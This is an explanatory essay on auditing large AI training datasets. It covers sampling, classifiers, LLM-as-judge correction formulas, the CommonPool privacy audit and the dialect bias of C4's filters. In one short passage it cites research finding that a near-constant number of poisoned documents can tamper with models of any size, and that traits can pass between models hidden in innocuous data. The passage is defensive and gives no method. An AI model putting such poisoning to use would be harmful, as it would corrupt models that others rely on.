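Some critics would reject much of this work because they consider social categories too unstable to measure. There is strong evidence that these categories change. Zhao and colleagues note that the racial categories in the United States census have changed significantly. Díaz and colleagues cite research suggesting that a list of disability terms compiled today would differ from one compiled 30 years ago. Categories can also do harm by seeming natural. For example, a dataset that records only two genders may reinforce the belief that there are only two.

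Díaz and colleagues respond by making measurements easy to repeat and revise. An audit can state which list of terms it used, and for which country and year. When the language changes, the next auditor updates the list and runs both versions on the same data. If the old list matches 10,000 mentions of disabled people and the new one matches 14,000, the extra 4,000 come from the change in the list. The auditor can then use the new list on newer data without mistaking a change in vocabulary for a change in representation.

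Tailoring measures to local contexts makes results harder to compare. A measure of ethnic representation designed for Brazil may mean little in Japan, and a company that wants a single worldwide score won't get one. But refusing to measure has drawbacks too. Without dialect categories, even unstable ones, nobody could have shown how C4's filter affected African American English.

This reply works better for measuring words than for classifying people. An auditor can count pages that use the word "deaf" without deciding who is deaf. But if the auditor guesses a stranger's race or gender from a photograph, that person may disagree and has no chance to say so. Jacobs and Wallach prefer that people describe themselves, and warn that inferring such characteristics is likely to cause harm even when the auditor is careful and means well. If nobody can ask the people pictured, the auditor can limit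 the report to totals, describe them as guesses about appearance, and then delete the guesses about individuals. It is better not to guess at all if the decision does not depend on those totals.

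## Measuring very large datasets with samples, word lists and classifiers

Reading a billion web pages at 30 seconds each would take one person more than 4,000 years of full-time work. An auditor who has defined a target and set a threshold can instead read and count a sample, run software over the whole dataset, or do both and use the sample to check the software.

The table compares the main instruments, with rough costs for a dataset the size of C4.

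| Instrument | Rough cost | Good for | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact counts | A few dollars of computing | Duplicates, lengths, websites | Useless for anything without an exact definition |
| Search | Days of indexing, then seconds per query | Known phrases and test questions | Misses rewordings |
| Word lists and patterns | Up to tens of dollars | Slurs, email addresses | Miss euphemisms and flag innocent uses |
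| Metadata | About a dollar | Where and when data appeared | Often missing or wrong |
| Human reading | Half a minute or more per item | Meaning and context | Too slow for rare items |
| Trained classifier | Labelled examples, then tens of dollars | Common properties | Mostly false alarms when the property is rare |
| Language model as judge | Over $10,000 for every document, far less for a sample | Definitions that depend on context | Errors that are hard to predict |

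### Counting and searching everything

Software can count some properties exactly, even in the largest open datasets. In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) ran 16 kinds of analysis on ten datasets totalling more than 35 terabytes, including C4 and the captions of LAION-2B-en. Their software either goes through every document and counts something, or builds an index for finding every document that contains a phrase.

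To find duplicates, the program converts each document into a short fingerprint and counts the fingerprints. Identical texts always get the same fingerprint, and different texts almost never share one. Holding every document in memory and comparing them would take more than 800 gigabytes for C4. The fingerprint method took less than nine minutes for C4 and cost about $1.40. The full set of analyses took about 47 hours on one large rented machine and cost $443, excluding the search index.

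Elazar and colleagues found that 54 per cent of the captions in LAION-2B-en, about 1.25 billion, have exactly the same text as at least one other caption. "Front Cover" appears a million times. The lower estimate that Birhane and colleagues cite counts duplicate pairs of image and text, and different pictures can share a caption. Even an exact count therefore depends on how the auditor defines a duplicate.

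Counts can also reveal problems that nobody was looking for. The researchers plotted document lengths in The Pile, another open text collection, and found that nearly 1 per cent of its documents were exactly 8,194 characters long. These were mathematics exercises that someone had cut off at that length. An auditor can look for spikes like this without knowing what might cause them.

The search index helps measure test-set overlap. Elazar and colleagues searched four of the datasets for questions from 82 benchmarks. One of them, RedPajama, contained every test question from COPA, a benchmark of everyday reasoning, but 67 of the benchmarks had less than 5 per cent of their questions in any of the four datasets. The search finds only exact matches, so it would miss a lightly reworded question.

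An index this large takes days to build and is expensive to run, so many auditors will want to use someone else's. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) gives researchers access to several of its indexes on request, but according to its *Corpora* page, it cannot give access to those for LAION or The Pile for legal reasons. *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (2024) lists other tools, including one that matches text despite small differences in wording and one that finds images similar to a query.

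### Word lists, patterns and metadata

A word list also counts words exactly, but the auditor usually cares about what they mean. Elazar and colleagues found toxic language in 0.01 per cent of C4's documents with a word list and in 5.75 per cent with a classifier. C4's makers had already removed pages containing words on a similar list, so the low figure mostly shows that their filter had worked as designed. An auditor should therefore avoid measuring a dataset with the tool that filtered it. For example, CLIP would find few badly matched captions in LAION-400M, because LAION used CLIP to filter them out.

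The classifier's figure may also be wrong. The researchers ran the classifier on each sentence and counted a document as toxic if it flagged any of them. If such a classifier wrongly flags one harmless sentence in 500, it will flag nearly 10 per cent of harmless documents that are 50 sentences long. This may partly explain why around 10 per cent of the documents in two collections of scientific papers counted as toxic, compared with 1 per cent of LAION's captions, which are usually about ten words long.

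Patterns match the shape of text instead of particular words. The phone-number pattern that Elazar and colleagues used matched 505 million strings in The Stack, a collection of computer code. They checked 100 matches by hand, and only nine were phone numbers, because code is full of other long numbers. In C4, 92 per cent of the matches were correct, so a pattern that works well on web pages can fail on code.

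They estimated from this check that The Stack contains about 45 million phone numbers. But they checked only 100 matches, so the share that are phone numbers could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 16 per cent, which would mean roughly 20 to 80 million numbers. They did not estimate how many numbers the pattern missed. It looks for digits grouped as they are in North America, so it probably missed many from elsewhere.

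Metadata, such as web addresses and dates, is the cheapest thing to count. Counting the websites in C4 took under six minutes and cost about a dollar. But metadata contains mistakes. The most common entry recorded as a web address in LAION-2B-en is the word "UNLIKELY", which appears 33,142 times, probably because a program misread the original pages. Even a correct address identifies only an item's source, which may be a poor guide to its content.

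### Why most alarms are false

A classifier learns from labelled examples to recognise a property such as hatefulness. Its accuracy has two parts: sensitivity, the share of items with the property that it flags, and specificity, the share of items without the property that it does not flag.

Suppose 0.1 per cent of a billion documents are hateful, and a classifier has a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 99 per cent. The table shows the results of running the classifier on all of them.

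| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 900,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Not hateful | 9,990,000 | 989,010,000 | 999,000,000 |
| Total | 10,890,000 | 989,110,000 | 1,000,000,000 |

The classifier flags about 10.9 million documents, and only 8 per cent of them are hateful. It wrongly flags just 1 per cent of harmless documents, but there are so many of these that the false positives outnumber the correctly flagged documents by eleven to one. An auditor who reported the flagged share as the prevalence would say that 1.1 per cent of the dataset was hateful, which is eleven times too high.

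The classifier's test results may not show this problem. If half the documents in the test set were hateful, 99 per cent of the classifier's flags would be correct. An auditor therefore needs to know how common the property was in the test data before relying on a published accuracy figure.

A second, more accurate check can remove many of the false alarms. If a language model with a sensitivity of 95 per cent and a specificity of 99 per cent checked only the flagged documents, it would keep 855,000 of the hateful ones and about 100,000 of the others, so about 90 per cent of what remained would be hateful. This optimistically assumes that the classifier and the language model make unrelated mistakes. Both could mislabel a page that quotes slurs in order to criticise them, for example. The second check also cannot recover the 100,000 hateful documents that the classifier missed.

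### Correcting the observed rate

If the auditor only wants to know the prevalence, and does not need to find the individual documents, a formula can correct for the classifier's errors:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language models that judge text. In the example, the observed rate is 1.089 per cent, so the formula gives (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00089 ÷ 0.89 = 0.1 per cent, which is the true rate.

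But the formula requires the specificity, which the auditor can only estimate from documents that people have labelled. An error of a tenth of a percentage point in that estimate is as large as the prevalence itself. If the true specificity is 99 per cent, an estimate of 98.9 per cent gives a prevalence of about −0.01 per cent, which is impossible, and an estimate of 99.1 per cent gives about 0.21 per cent, roughly twice the true figure.

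To estimate the specificity to within 0.1 points, the auditor would have to label about 38,000 harmless documents. With roughly the same work, the auditor could label 38,000 random documents without using the classifier, find about 38 hateful ones, and estimate the prevalence to within about 0.03 points. When a property is this rare, running a classifier on the whole dataset and correcting its results can give a worse estimate than labeling a random sample.

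Recent studies of AI systems have run into the same difficulty. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a model to judge whether other models had recommended films that were missing from a catalogue. The researchers estimated the judge's specificity for that catalogue from three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the formula to estimate how many of 65,704 pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. The judge had wrongly marked 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs as similar, so the researchers set the corrected rate to zero whenever the observed rate was below 3.2 per cent. With so few pairs, the true error rate could be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 9 per cent. The researchers sensibly allowed for this by repeating the calculation 10,000 times with varying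 error rates.

The formula also cannot help when the instrument finds nothing, because an observed rate of zero gives a corrected rate of zero or less, whatever the sensitivity. *Catching One in Five* (2026) tested a model that checked conversations with automated customer-service agents. The model caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect that people had identified, and in one batch it reported no defects where people confirmed 23.

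Using error rates from another dataset saves labelling but is risky. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends first checking the formula's denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. If it is 0.3, the formula turns an error of one point in the observed rate into an error of more than three points. The denominator can also vary a lot with the material. When one model judged answers to biology questions, it was about 0.09 for answers from one system and 0.38 for answers from another. In Fiedler's simulations, applying one system's error rates to a very different system sometimes gave a worse comparison than making no correction.

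Fiedler studied model answers, but dataset auditors should expect the same problem and take error rates from the dataset under audit. Even then, they should not judge the correction by its denominator alone. In the example of hateful documents, the denominator is high, at 0.89, but the correction still fails because such documents are so rare.

### How many documents to read

Reading a random sample avoids the classifier's errors, but it reveals little about rare items. Suppose an auditor reads 10,000 random documents from a billion and finds nothing hateful. If 0.03 per cent of the dataset were hateful, the chance of finding none would be 0.9997 to the power of 10,000, or about 5 per cent. The auditor can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 0.03 per cent, but the dataset could still contain almost 300,000 hateful documents.

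If an auditor reads a random sample and finds no hateful documents, dividing three by the number read gives an approximate upper limit on the hateful share of the dataset. To show with the same confidence that a billion documents contain fewer than 1,000 hateful ones, the auditor would have to read three million and find none.

These calculations work only if the sample is random. Large datasets usually come as thousands of files, and each file may hold documents from one source or period, so the first 10,000 documents in the first file may not represent the whole dataset. Choosing documents at random from the whole collection is safer, though retrieving them takes longer.

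Stratified sampling makes better use of the readers' time. The auditor divides the dataset into groups, or strata, takes a random sample from each, and multiplies each group's rate by its size. The auditor takes disproportionately large samples from groups where the property is likely to be common.

The classifier from the earlier example can provide the groups. Of the 10,000 documents, the auditor might take 2,500 from the 10.9 million that the classifier flagged and 7,500 from the 989 million that it did not. The first sample would contain about 207 hateful documents, which puts the number in the flagged group between roughly 780,000 and 1.02 million. The second sample would contain less than one on average. If it contains none, the unflagged group could still contain up to about 400,000. The estimate for the whole dataset would then be about 0.8 to 1.4 million.

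A simple random sample of 10,000 would typically contain ten hateful documents, which gives a much wider range, from about 480,000 to 1.8 million. Stratifying improves the estimate, and auditors don't need to know the classifier's specificity, because people have read documents from both groups. A bad classifier would make the estimate less precise but not bias it. Auditors can also divide a dataset by website, language or date, which helps if a problem is concentrated in a few of the resulting groups.

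*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a more flexible system that produces daily estimates for an online platform. In this kind of sampling, a model's score for each item sets its chance of selection, and the estimate gives more weight to items that were less likely to be selected. A sampled item that had a 1 in 100 chance counts as 100 items, and one that had a 1 in 100,000 chance counts as 100,000. A single violation among the unlikely items can therefore change the estimate dramatically. Setting a minimum chance of selection reduces this risk. The platform's system uses a language model to label the sample, so people have less to read, but the labeller's errors again affect the estimate.

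Human readers also make errors, and the same problem arises when the property is rare. If readers wrongly mark one harmless document in 200 as hateful, a random sample of 10,000 will produce about 50 false alarms and only ten true cases. A second person can check all the marked documents because there are so few. The second reader should also see some unmarked documents, mixed in with the marked ones, so that the check can catch hateful documents the first reader missed.

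### Language models as judges

A language model can apply a written definition with exceptions, such as one that counts slurs unless the writer is quoting someone else, without needing thousands of labelled examples. The auditor can give it much the same guidelines they would give a human annotator. Cost is still a limit. At an assumed price of ten cents per million tokens, judging all 156 billion tokens of C4 would cost $15,600, while judging a random million of its documents would cost about $43.

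A million documents are plenty for estimating most rates, so the main uncertainty comes from the judge's mistakes. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) tested for relationships in data while treating a language model's labels as correct. In 30 to 38 per cent of cases it found relationships that did not exist, although the statistical test was supposed to limit this to 5 per cent. An auditor comparing how two groups appear in a dataset could easily make the same mistake if the judge is slightly more likely to label text about one of them as hostile.

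A judge can also get the total nearly right while misclassifying many individual items. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the judge misclassified 24 items, but its 8 false positives offset half of its 16 false negatives, so the overall rate was off by only 4 points. Such a judge may be accurate enough to estimate a rate, but not to decide which items to delete.

An audit may be circular if the judge resembles the system that produced or selected the data. Suppose a developer uses a language model to choose "high-quality" pages, and an auditor then asks a related model to rate them. The ratings will probably be good even if both models undervalue the same dialects, because the audit has mostly measured how far the two models agree. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges a similar weakness, since its judge came from the same company as one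 of the four models the judge assessed. The paper defends this choice by noting that it checked the judge against human labels and reported the remaining errors. This is a good defence, provided the human labels are independent.

Those labels were not completely independent, because the labelling form showed the judge's verdict. People tend to shift their judgements towards an answer they have seen. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, saw this when 71 people tested a shopping chatbot with and without help from AI agents. With help, the share of their attempts that made the chatbot fail rose from 4.0 to 14.2 per cent, and they tried a wider range of approaches. But when an agent judged whether a response was a failure, they often accepted its verdict with little change. For dataset audits, this suggests using models freely to look for problems, but hiding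 the models' verdicts from anyone whose labels will be used to check them.

### Correcting a model with a small human sample

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines a model's labels for a large collection with human labels for a small random part of it. For a rate, the calculation is simple:

corrected rate = human rate + w × (model's rate on everything − model's rate on the checked sample)

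The weight w sets how much the model contributes, and the original method uses a weight of 1.

Suppose a model marks 4.0 per cent of a million documents as hateful. In a random sample of 2,000 of them, the model marked 4.2 per cent as hateful, but people who check the sample mark only 3.0 per cent. The model's figure for the sample is 1.2 points too high, so the corrected estimate for the full million is 4.0 − 1.2, or 2.8 per cent.

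The precision of this estimate depends on how often the model's labels differ from the human labels. Suppose they differ for 48 of the 2,000 documents. The model marks 36 as hateful that people consider harmless, and misses 12 that people consider hateful. The margin of error is then about 0.7 points. The human labels alone would have given 3.0 per cent with a margin of 0.75 points, so adding a million model labels barely reduces the margin.

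Choosing a better weight helps more. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, and that a well-chosen weight makes it at least as precise as an estimate from the human labels alone. The best weight here is about 0.57. The table compares the results with those of the sensitivity and specificity formula, using error rates from the same 2,000 documents.

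| Method | Estimate | Margin of error (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 3.0% | ±0.75 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity formula | 2.7% | ±0.84 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, weight 1 | 2.8% | ±0.68 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, best weight | 2.9% | ±0.56 points |

The formula does worst. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that it is always less precise than prediction-powered inference in large samples. The formula has to estimate two error rates and divide by a number less than 1, which magnifies any mistake. Its remaining advantage is that it can use error rates from a separate set of examples, if the auditor has good reason to think they apply.

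*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a rule of thumb for when a model is worth using. The model reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction roughly equal to the square of the correlation between its labels and the human ones. In the example, the squared correlation is 0.44, so the auditor needs about 44 per cent fewer human labels for the same precision. If the model and the people had disagreed about only six documents, with the model marking 62 and the people 60, the squared correlation would be about 0.90 and the margin would shrink to 0.24 points.

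The rule also shows why the method helps little with rare properties. When only 0.1 per cent of documents are hateful, a classifier that catches 90 per cent of them and correctly clears 99 per cent of the rest has a squared correlation with the truth of about 0.07. It would save an auditor about 7 per cent of the reading. The same classifier saves much more when it is used to choose which documents people read, as in stratified sampling.

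Researchers are combining the two ideas. *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation* (2026) describes methods that choose documents for human checking as the work goes on, including one that uses a language model's stated confidence in its answers. Auditors can also keep a judge's probabilities instead of only its labels. If a judge gives one document a 51 per cent chance of being hateful and another a 99 per cent chance, recording both as "hateful" discards the difference. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) found that keeping such probabilities can make later analysis more precise.

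Whether correcting a model's labels is worthwhile depends on the budget for human labels. In the tests reported in *Large Language Model Hacking*, correction brought the rate of false findings down to the intended 5 per cent with as few as 100 human labels. With 1,000 human labels, though, using those alone gave the best balance between false findings and missed ones. A team that can label a few thousand documents should first work out the margin of error from the human labels alone, and add a model only if that margin is too wide for the decision.

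### The CommonPool privacy audit

In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) used most of these instruments to audit DataComp CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion captioned images from the web, released in 2023 as a follow-up to LAION-5B. CommonPool's creators had tried to protect privacy, mainly by including software that blurs faces when someone downloads the images.

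The researchers downloaded a random 0.1 per cent of the dataset, or 12.8 million entries, in April 2025. By then, 21.4 per cent of the links no longer worked. They used software to read text in the images, then ran a detector for personal information on that text and the captions. The detector often mistook random strings of digits for identity or account numbers, so they used it only to find candidates and had people check them. They found credit cards, passports, driving licences and birth certificates, including children's.

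To estimate the number of résumés, they searched the text in the images for words such as "curriculum vitae" and were able to download 3,634 matching images. People judged 805 of these to be legible résumés or cover letters that did not look fake. The researchers then searched online for each applicant and counted a document only if it matched a public profile or news article on at least three details, such as job title, city and university. This left 168 documents, some of which gave home addresses, disabilities, or the birth dates of the applicant's children.

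The sample was a thousandth of the dataset, so 168 documents in it correspond to about 168,000 in the whole. Hong and colleagues give a range of 136,000 to 200,000. They call this a lower bound because their search words were in English, the software could misread an image, and a real person may have no public profile. The estimate is of images, not people, and at least 20 of the 168 were copies that appeared on more than one image-hosting site.

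To audit face blurring in CommonPool, Hong and colleagues compared the free face detector its creators had used with a commercial one. In a random sample of 100,000 images, the commercial detector detected a face in 1,445 where the free one did not. People checked all 1,445 and confirmed human faces in 854. Another 357 were drawings or cartoons, and 234 contained no face. Scaled up to 12.8 billion images, this means the free detector would leave faces unblurred in 100 to 119 million.

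This is a lower bound too, because human checkers never saw the faces that both detectors missed. But many of the unblurred faces are very small, so the figure overstates how many people a stranger could easily recognise. It also applies to the dataset as released, before some of the links died.

If the researchers had relied on the commercial detector alone, they would have reported about 185 million images. Checking 1,445 images by hand, a manageable number, lowered the estimate by about 40%, to roughly 109 million.

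Metadata was less useful for finding children's information. The researchers selected about 13,000 images from websites that an internet company classifies as safe for children, but these were mostly toys and cartoons. Of 315 images from sites in programmes for complying with American children's privacy law, 14 showed a child's face. The photographs and documents that revealed the most about children often came from news sites and blogs, which a search of children's websites would miss.

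The range for résumés accounts only for random sampling error, not for mistakes by the text-reading software or disagreements about what counts as a match. But each step either could only miss true cases or had people confirm them, so the claim that there are at least 136,000 such images is convincing. An estimate of the true total would have been far less certain, because the researchers would have needed to know how many résumés they had missed.

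### What prevalence leaves out

Prevalence gives every item the same weight, although some items are far more harmful than others. Adding ten passports to a dataset of a million business email addresses barely changes its rate of personal information. Hong and colleagues point out that the presence of sensitive content can raise legal questions, however small its share. An auditor can therefore report the most serious kinds of content separately and describe examples, with the personal details altered.

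A single rate also does not show where the problem is. A developer can remove a million hateful documents by dropping one forum if they all come from it, but needs another method if they are spread over 500,000 websites. The auditor should therefore record the source of every confirmed case and check whether a few sources account for most of them.

A group of items can make up a different share of a dataset than of the data used in training, because developers often repeat sources they consider valuable. Elazar and colleagues found that about two-thirds of the documents in The Pile belong to groups of duplicates, largely because its creators deliberately included some sources more than once. If a developer plans to use one source three times and another once, the audit should count each item from the first source three times and each item from the second once.

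Even a correctly weighted rate does not show how much a model will learn from the items. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that a small, nearly constant number of tampered documents could affect models of very different sizes, even though the larger models had trained on far more clean data. The same number of tampered documents is a smaller percentage of a larger dataset, so a tiny percentage does not prove that a dataset is safe.

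Some of a dataset's influence on a model may not be visible in its content. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model trained on text from another model, such as lists of numbers, sometimes picked up that model's traits even though the text never mentioned them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that adjusts only a small set of added weights, so the effect may be less general than it first seemed. No word list, classifier or human reader would find such a trait by examining the text. An auditor worried about this effect has to find out which model wrote the data and test a model trained on that data.

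## Acting on the results without adding new problems

If an audit finds that 3 per cent of a dataset is hateful, deleting that part before training is quick and inexpensive, but it can also remove text by the people the hatred targets and make the model worse at recognising abuse. Developers have other options, and the right one depends on what the dataset is for, whether anyone can still change it, and what kind of harm the audit found.

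### The possible responses

Díaz and colleagues list actions for four phases of development but do not compare the actions in detail. For each action, the table adds a reason to choose it and its main drawback.

| Phase | Action | Reason to choose it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting and processing data | Add data | Helps when a group or topic is scarce | Costs money, and synthetic data can repeat old faults |
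| | Remove data | Cheap, and unavoidable for illegal material | Takes harmless items too |
| | Tag data | Lets a model learn to recognise content it should not produce | The content stays in the dataset |
| | Flag for later tests | Costs almost nothing | Nobody may follow it up |
| | Decline to use the dataset | Avoids a problem nobody can repair | The alternative may be no better |
| Testing the model | Run extra benchmarks | Shows whether the problem reaches the model | Comes after the cost of training |
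| | Write a new benchmark | Covers a concern that existing tests miss | Slow, and the benchmark needs its own audit |
| Documentation | Publish warnings and name unsuitable uses | Reaches people who reuse the dataset | Easy to ignore |
| Release | Set licence terms or restrict access | Limits who uses the data and for what | Cannot recall copies already made |

A dataset's purpose narrows the options for acting on an audit. A team often cannot tell how a change to pretraining data will affect the model, so tags, flags and later tests become more attractive. Paying for new data is easier to justify for a benchmark.

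A team that did not build the dataset has fewer options. It can filter its own copy, but it cannot restore pages that an unknown earlier filter removed. An outside auditor usually cannot change anything and has to rely on warnings, which are weak on their own. For example, LAION's warnings about LAION-400M did not stop Google from using it.

Adding data often does less damage than removing it. Díaz and colleagues counted about 50 million female pronouns and 80 million male ones in C4. To raise the female share to 45 per cent, a team could add about 15 million female pronouns, or delete about 19 million male ones along with the text around them. Díaz and colleagues also mention an easier method, copying sentences and swapping the pronouns, and cite research in which this reduced gender bias without much effect on benchmark scores. The method suits invented sentences about doctors and nurses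 better than history, where swapping "he" for "she" would make many sentences false.

### What C4's word list removed

Dodge and colleagues could study the effects of C4's word list because they had a version of the dataset made without it. The list was meant to stop a search engine from suggesting rude words. In C4, it removed about 30 million pages. Those pages averaged roughly 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for the pages that stayed. A filter that deletes a page for a single word is more likely to delete long pages, because they contain more words that could match.

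To see what the lost pages were about, the researchers randomly sampled 100,000 of them and had a program sort them into 50 groups by vocabulary. Sixteen of the groups, with 31 per cent of the pages, were largely sexual. Some of the other groups contained hate speech, but others were about medicine, religion, law, infant care and video games.

Dodge and colleagues then searched for 22 kinds of identity term and used pointwise mutual information to measure how strongly each was associated with removal. Terms for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", were more strongly associated with it than racial and ethnic terms. This measure ranks the terms but does not give the share of pages removed for each group. The researchers also read a sample of 50 pages and judged 22 per cent of those mentioning "lesbian", and 36 per cent of those mentioning "gay", to be inoffensive or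 non-sexual. So the list correctly removed most of these pages, but it also wrongly removed many ordinary ones, on subjects such as marriage and dating.

They do report removal rates for dialects. They used a classifier trained on 60 million tweets and census data to link wording with the demographics of the places where people tweeted.

| Dialect, according to the classifier | Pages the word list removed | Share of C4 afterwards |
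|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | About 2% |

A later study supports these figures but also casts some doubt on them. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used the same classifier and found 447,032 documents in African American English without the word list and 280,604 with it, a fall of 37 per cent. They also asked three native speakers with training in linguistics to read about 1,000 of the texts. The readers recognised the dialect in 45 per cent of texts where the classifier's confidence was 50 to 60 per cent, but in only 23 per cent where it was above 90 per cent. The classifier seems to react to clues such as the names of rap artists. The 42 per cent figure may therefore partly describe pages of explicit song lyrics, and the rate for everyday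 writing could be quite different.

The word list did achieve some of what its users wanted. In the version without the list, the readers considered 48 per cent of the texts in which they recognised the dialect unsuitable for a language model to produce. In C4, they considered 29 per cent of the same kind of text unsuitable. These percentages are rough, because the readers often disagreed about what was suitable (kappa was only 0.19).

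Newer filters may have the same fault. Deas and colleagues tested 16 of them, including toxicity classifiers and models that rate a page's educational value, and 13 were more likely to remove African American English than the English of white Americans. They chose the texts with the doubtful dialect classifier, which weakens the result. Still, a team should not assume that a trained model is fairer than a word list without checking.

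### When the filter is aimed at the right thing

A filter can do damage even if it removes only what the team wanted to remove. Díaz and colleagues searched LAION-400M for sexual images whose captions mention identities such as "lesbian", "bisexual" and "transgender". A team training an image generator has good reasons to remove such images, since few products should generate sexual pictures and the people shown often did not agree to publication. But Díaz and colleagues warn that removing them could also remove nearly half the mentions of some identity terms.

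Suppose 100,000 of 400 million captions mention one of these terms, and 48,000 of those accompany sexual images. If the filter removes 2 per cent of the dataset, including all 48,000, mentions of the term fall from one caption in 4,000 to about one in 7,500. This corrects the degrading association but leaves too few examples of the term. The team can make up the shortage with ordinary pictures of the people it describes, perhaps from a licensed photograph library.

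Díaz and colleagues suggest tagging sexual text instead of removing it, so that a model can still learn to detect it. Tagging is less suitable for sexual images, because pictures of people who never consented would stay in the dataset.

In their other example, about older people in C4, they found about 110,000 uses of terms for old age, or fewer than one for every 3,000 pages, often near words such as "dementia", "degeneration" and "frail". A team could make this portrayal less negative by deleting pages with those words. In the 2023 version of the framework, Díaz and colleagues warn that this option, although one of the cheapest, would leave older people even more under-represented. In the 2024 version, they are more favourable to filtering and suggest that it may suit specific words such as "frail".

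The earlier warning is the better guide for pretraining data. Doctors and carers also write about frail patients, and a filter that deletes a page over a single word, as C4's word list did, can remove their writing too. Both versions recommend adding new or synthetic text about older people, if the team can afford it, and training models with and without the addition to see what changes.

### Three filters in a row

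Small losses add up when a dataset passes through several filters, as most web datasets do. Suppose 2 per cent of a dataset's million documents come from one group. A team applies a language filter, then a toxicity filter, then a quality filter. Each keeps 80 per cent of the group's remaining documents and 95 per cent of everyone else's.

| | Group's documents | Other documents | Group's share | Removed at this step |
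|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 20,000 | 980,000 | 2.00% | – |
| After the language filter | 16,000 | 931,000 | 1.69% | 5.3% |
| After the toxicity filter | 12,800 | 884,450 | 1.43% | 5.3% |
| After the quality filter | 10,240 | 840,228 | 1.20% | 5.2% |

The group loses nearly half its documents, while the whole dataset loses 15 per cent. A team that checked only the totals would see three unremarkable cuts of about 5 per cent.

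The calculation assumes that each filter removes the same fraction of whatever the previous one left. If all three flagged the same documents, the second and third would remove nothing more and the group's share would stay at 1.69 per cent. If each flagged a different fifth of the group's original documents, and a different twentieth of the rest, the share would fall to 0.95 per cent. Real filters probably fall between these extremes, since several may flag documents for the same informal spelling.

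To catch the loss, the team has to compare the number of each group's documents that remain after each filter with the number in the original dataset. Suppose it borrows the 80 per cent threshold from selection decisions and applies it to the group's survival rate relative to everyone else's. Every filter passes when judged separately, because 80 divided by 95 is 84 per cent. Counted from the original dataset, the ratio is 71 per cent after the toxicity filter and 60 per cent after the quality filter, so the cumulative check would have revealed the problem in time to adjust the toxicity filter. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) makes a similar argument about finished AI products, where separate checks of a model, its instructions and its safety filters can miss their combined effects.

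A small team can do this without classifying every document at every stage. It can mark 400 documents from the group and 400 others before any filtering, then check which remain after each stage. In this example, about 320, 256 and 205 of the group's documents would remain after successive stages, compared with 380, 361 and 343 of the others. People should confirm that the marked documents belong to the group, given how often the dialect classifier was wrong.

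### Removing toxic text and training a model on the rest

To learn how a filter affects the model, researchers have to train models on different versions of the data and compare the models, because none of these counts measures that effect.

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns. In one set of experiments, they used a tool called Perspective to score each document from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be toxic, and removed those above a chosen threshold. They then tested how much toxic text each model produced when given prompts meant to elicit it, how well it learned to recognise toxic text, and how well it answered unrelated questions. The table shows the results for the C4 dataset as percentage changes from a model trained on the unfiltered version.

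| What the filter removed | Data kept | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents scoring above 0.9 | 95% | −9% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Documents scoring above 0.5 | 76% | −35% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Documents scoring above 0.3 | 61% | −52% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| Pages with a word on C4's list | 79% | −26% | −1.8% | – |
| The least toxic 8% of documents | 92% | +16% | +1.4% | +1.7% |

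Filtering made the models produce less toxic text, but it also made them worse at recognising it. A company that wants to build a content moderator from such a model might do better to keep the toxic documents in the training data. C4's word list removed nearly as much data as the 0.5 threshold but reduced toxic output by less.

Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have answered questions less well simply because they had less data. They also used Perspective both to choose which documents to remove and to score the models' output, so the large falls in toxic output may partly reflect how Perspective defines toxicity. The recognition tests used separate datasets, so the evidence for the loss in recognition is more convincing.

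The study also found that filtering out low-quality text improved most of the models' answers but made their output more toxic. Books may be part of the reason, because the quality classifier rated them highly and they contain a lot of profanity and sex. But removing the highest-quality text also raised toxicity, so the quality score cannot fully explain the effect.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

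Most developers train a pretrained model further to behave well before they release it, and this can change which pretraining dataset is best. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained models with a billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan text made up between 0 and 25 per cent of the total, and they trained two models for each mixture. They kept the amount of C4 text the same, so a loss of clean data could not explain the results.

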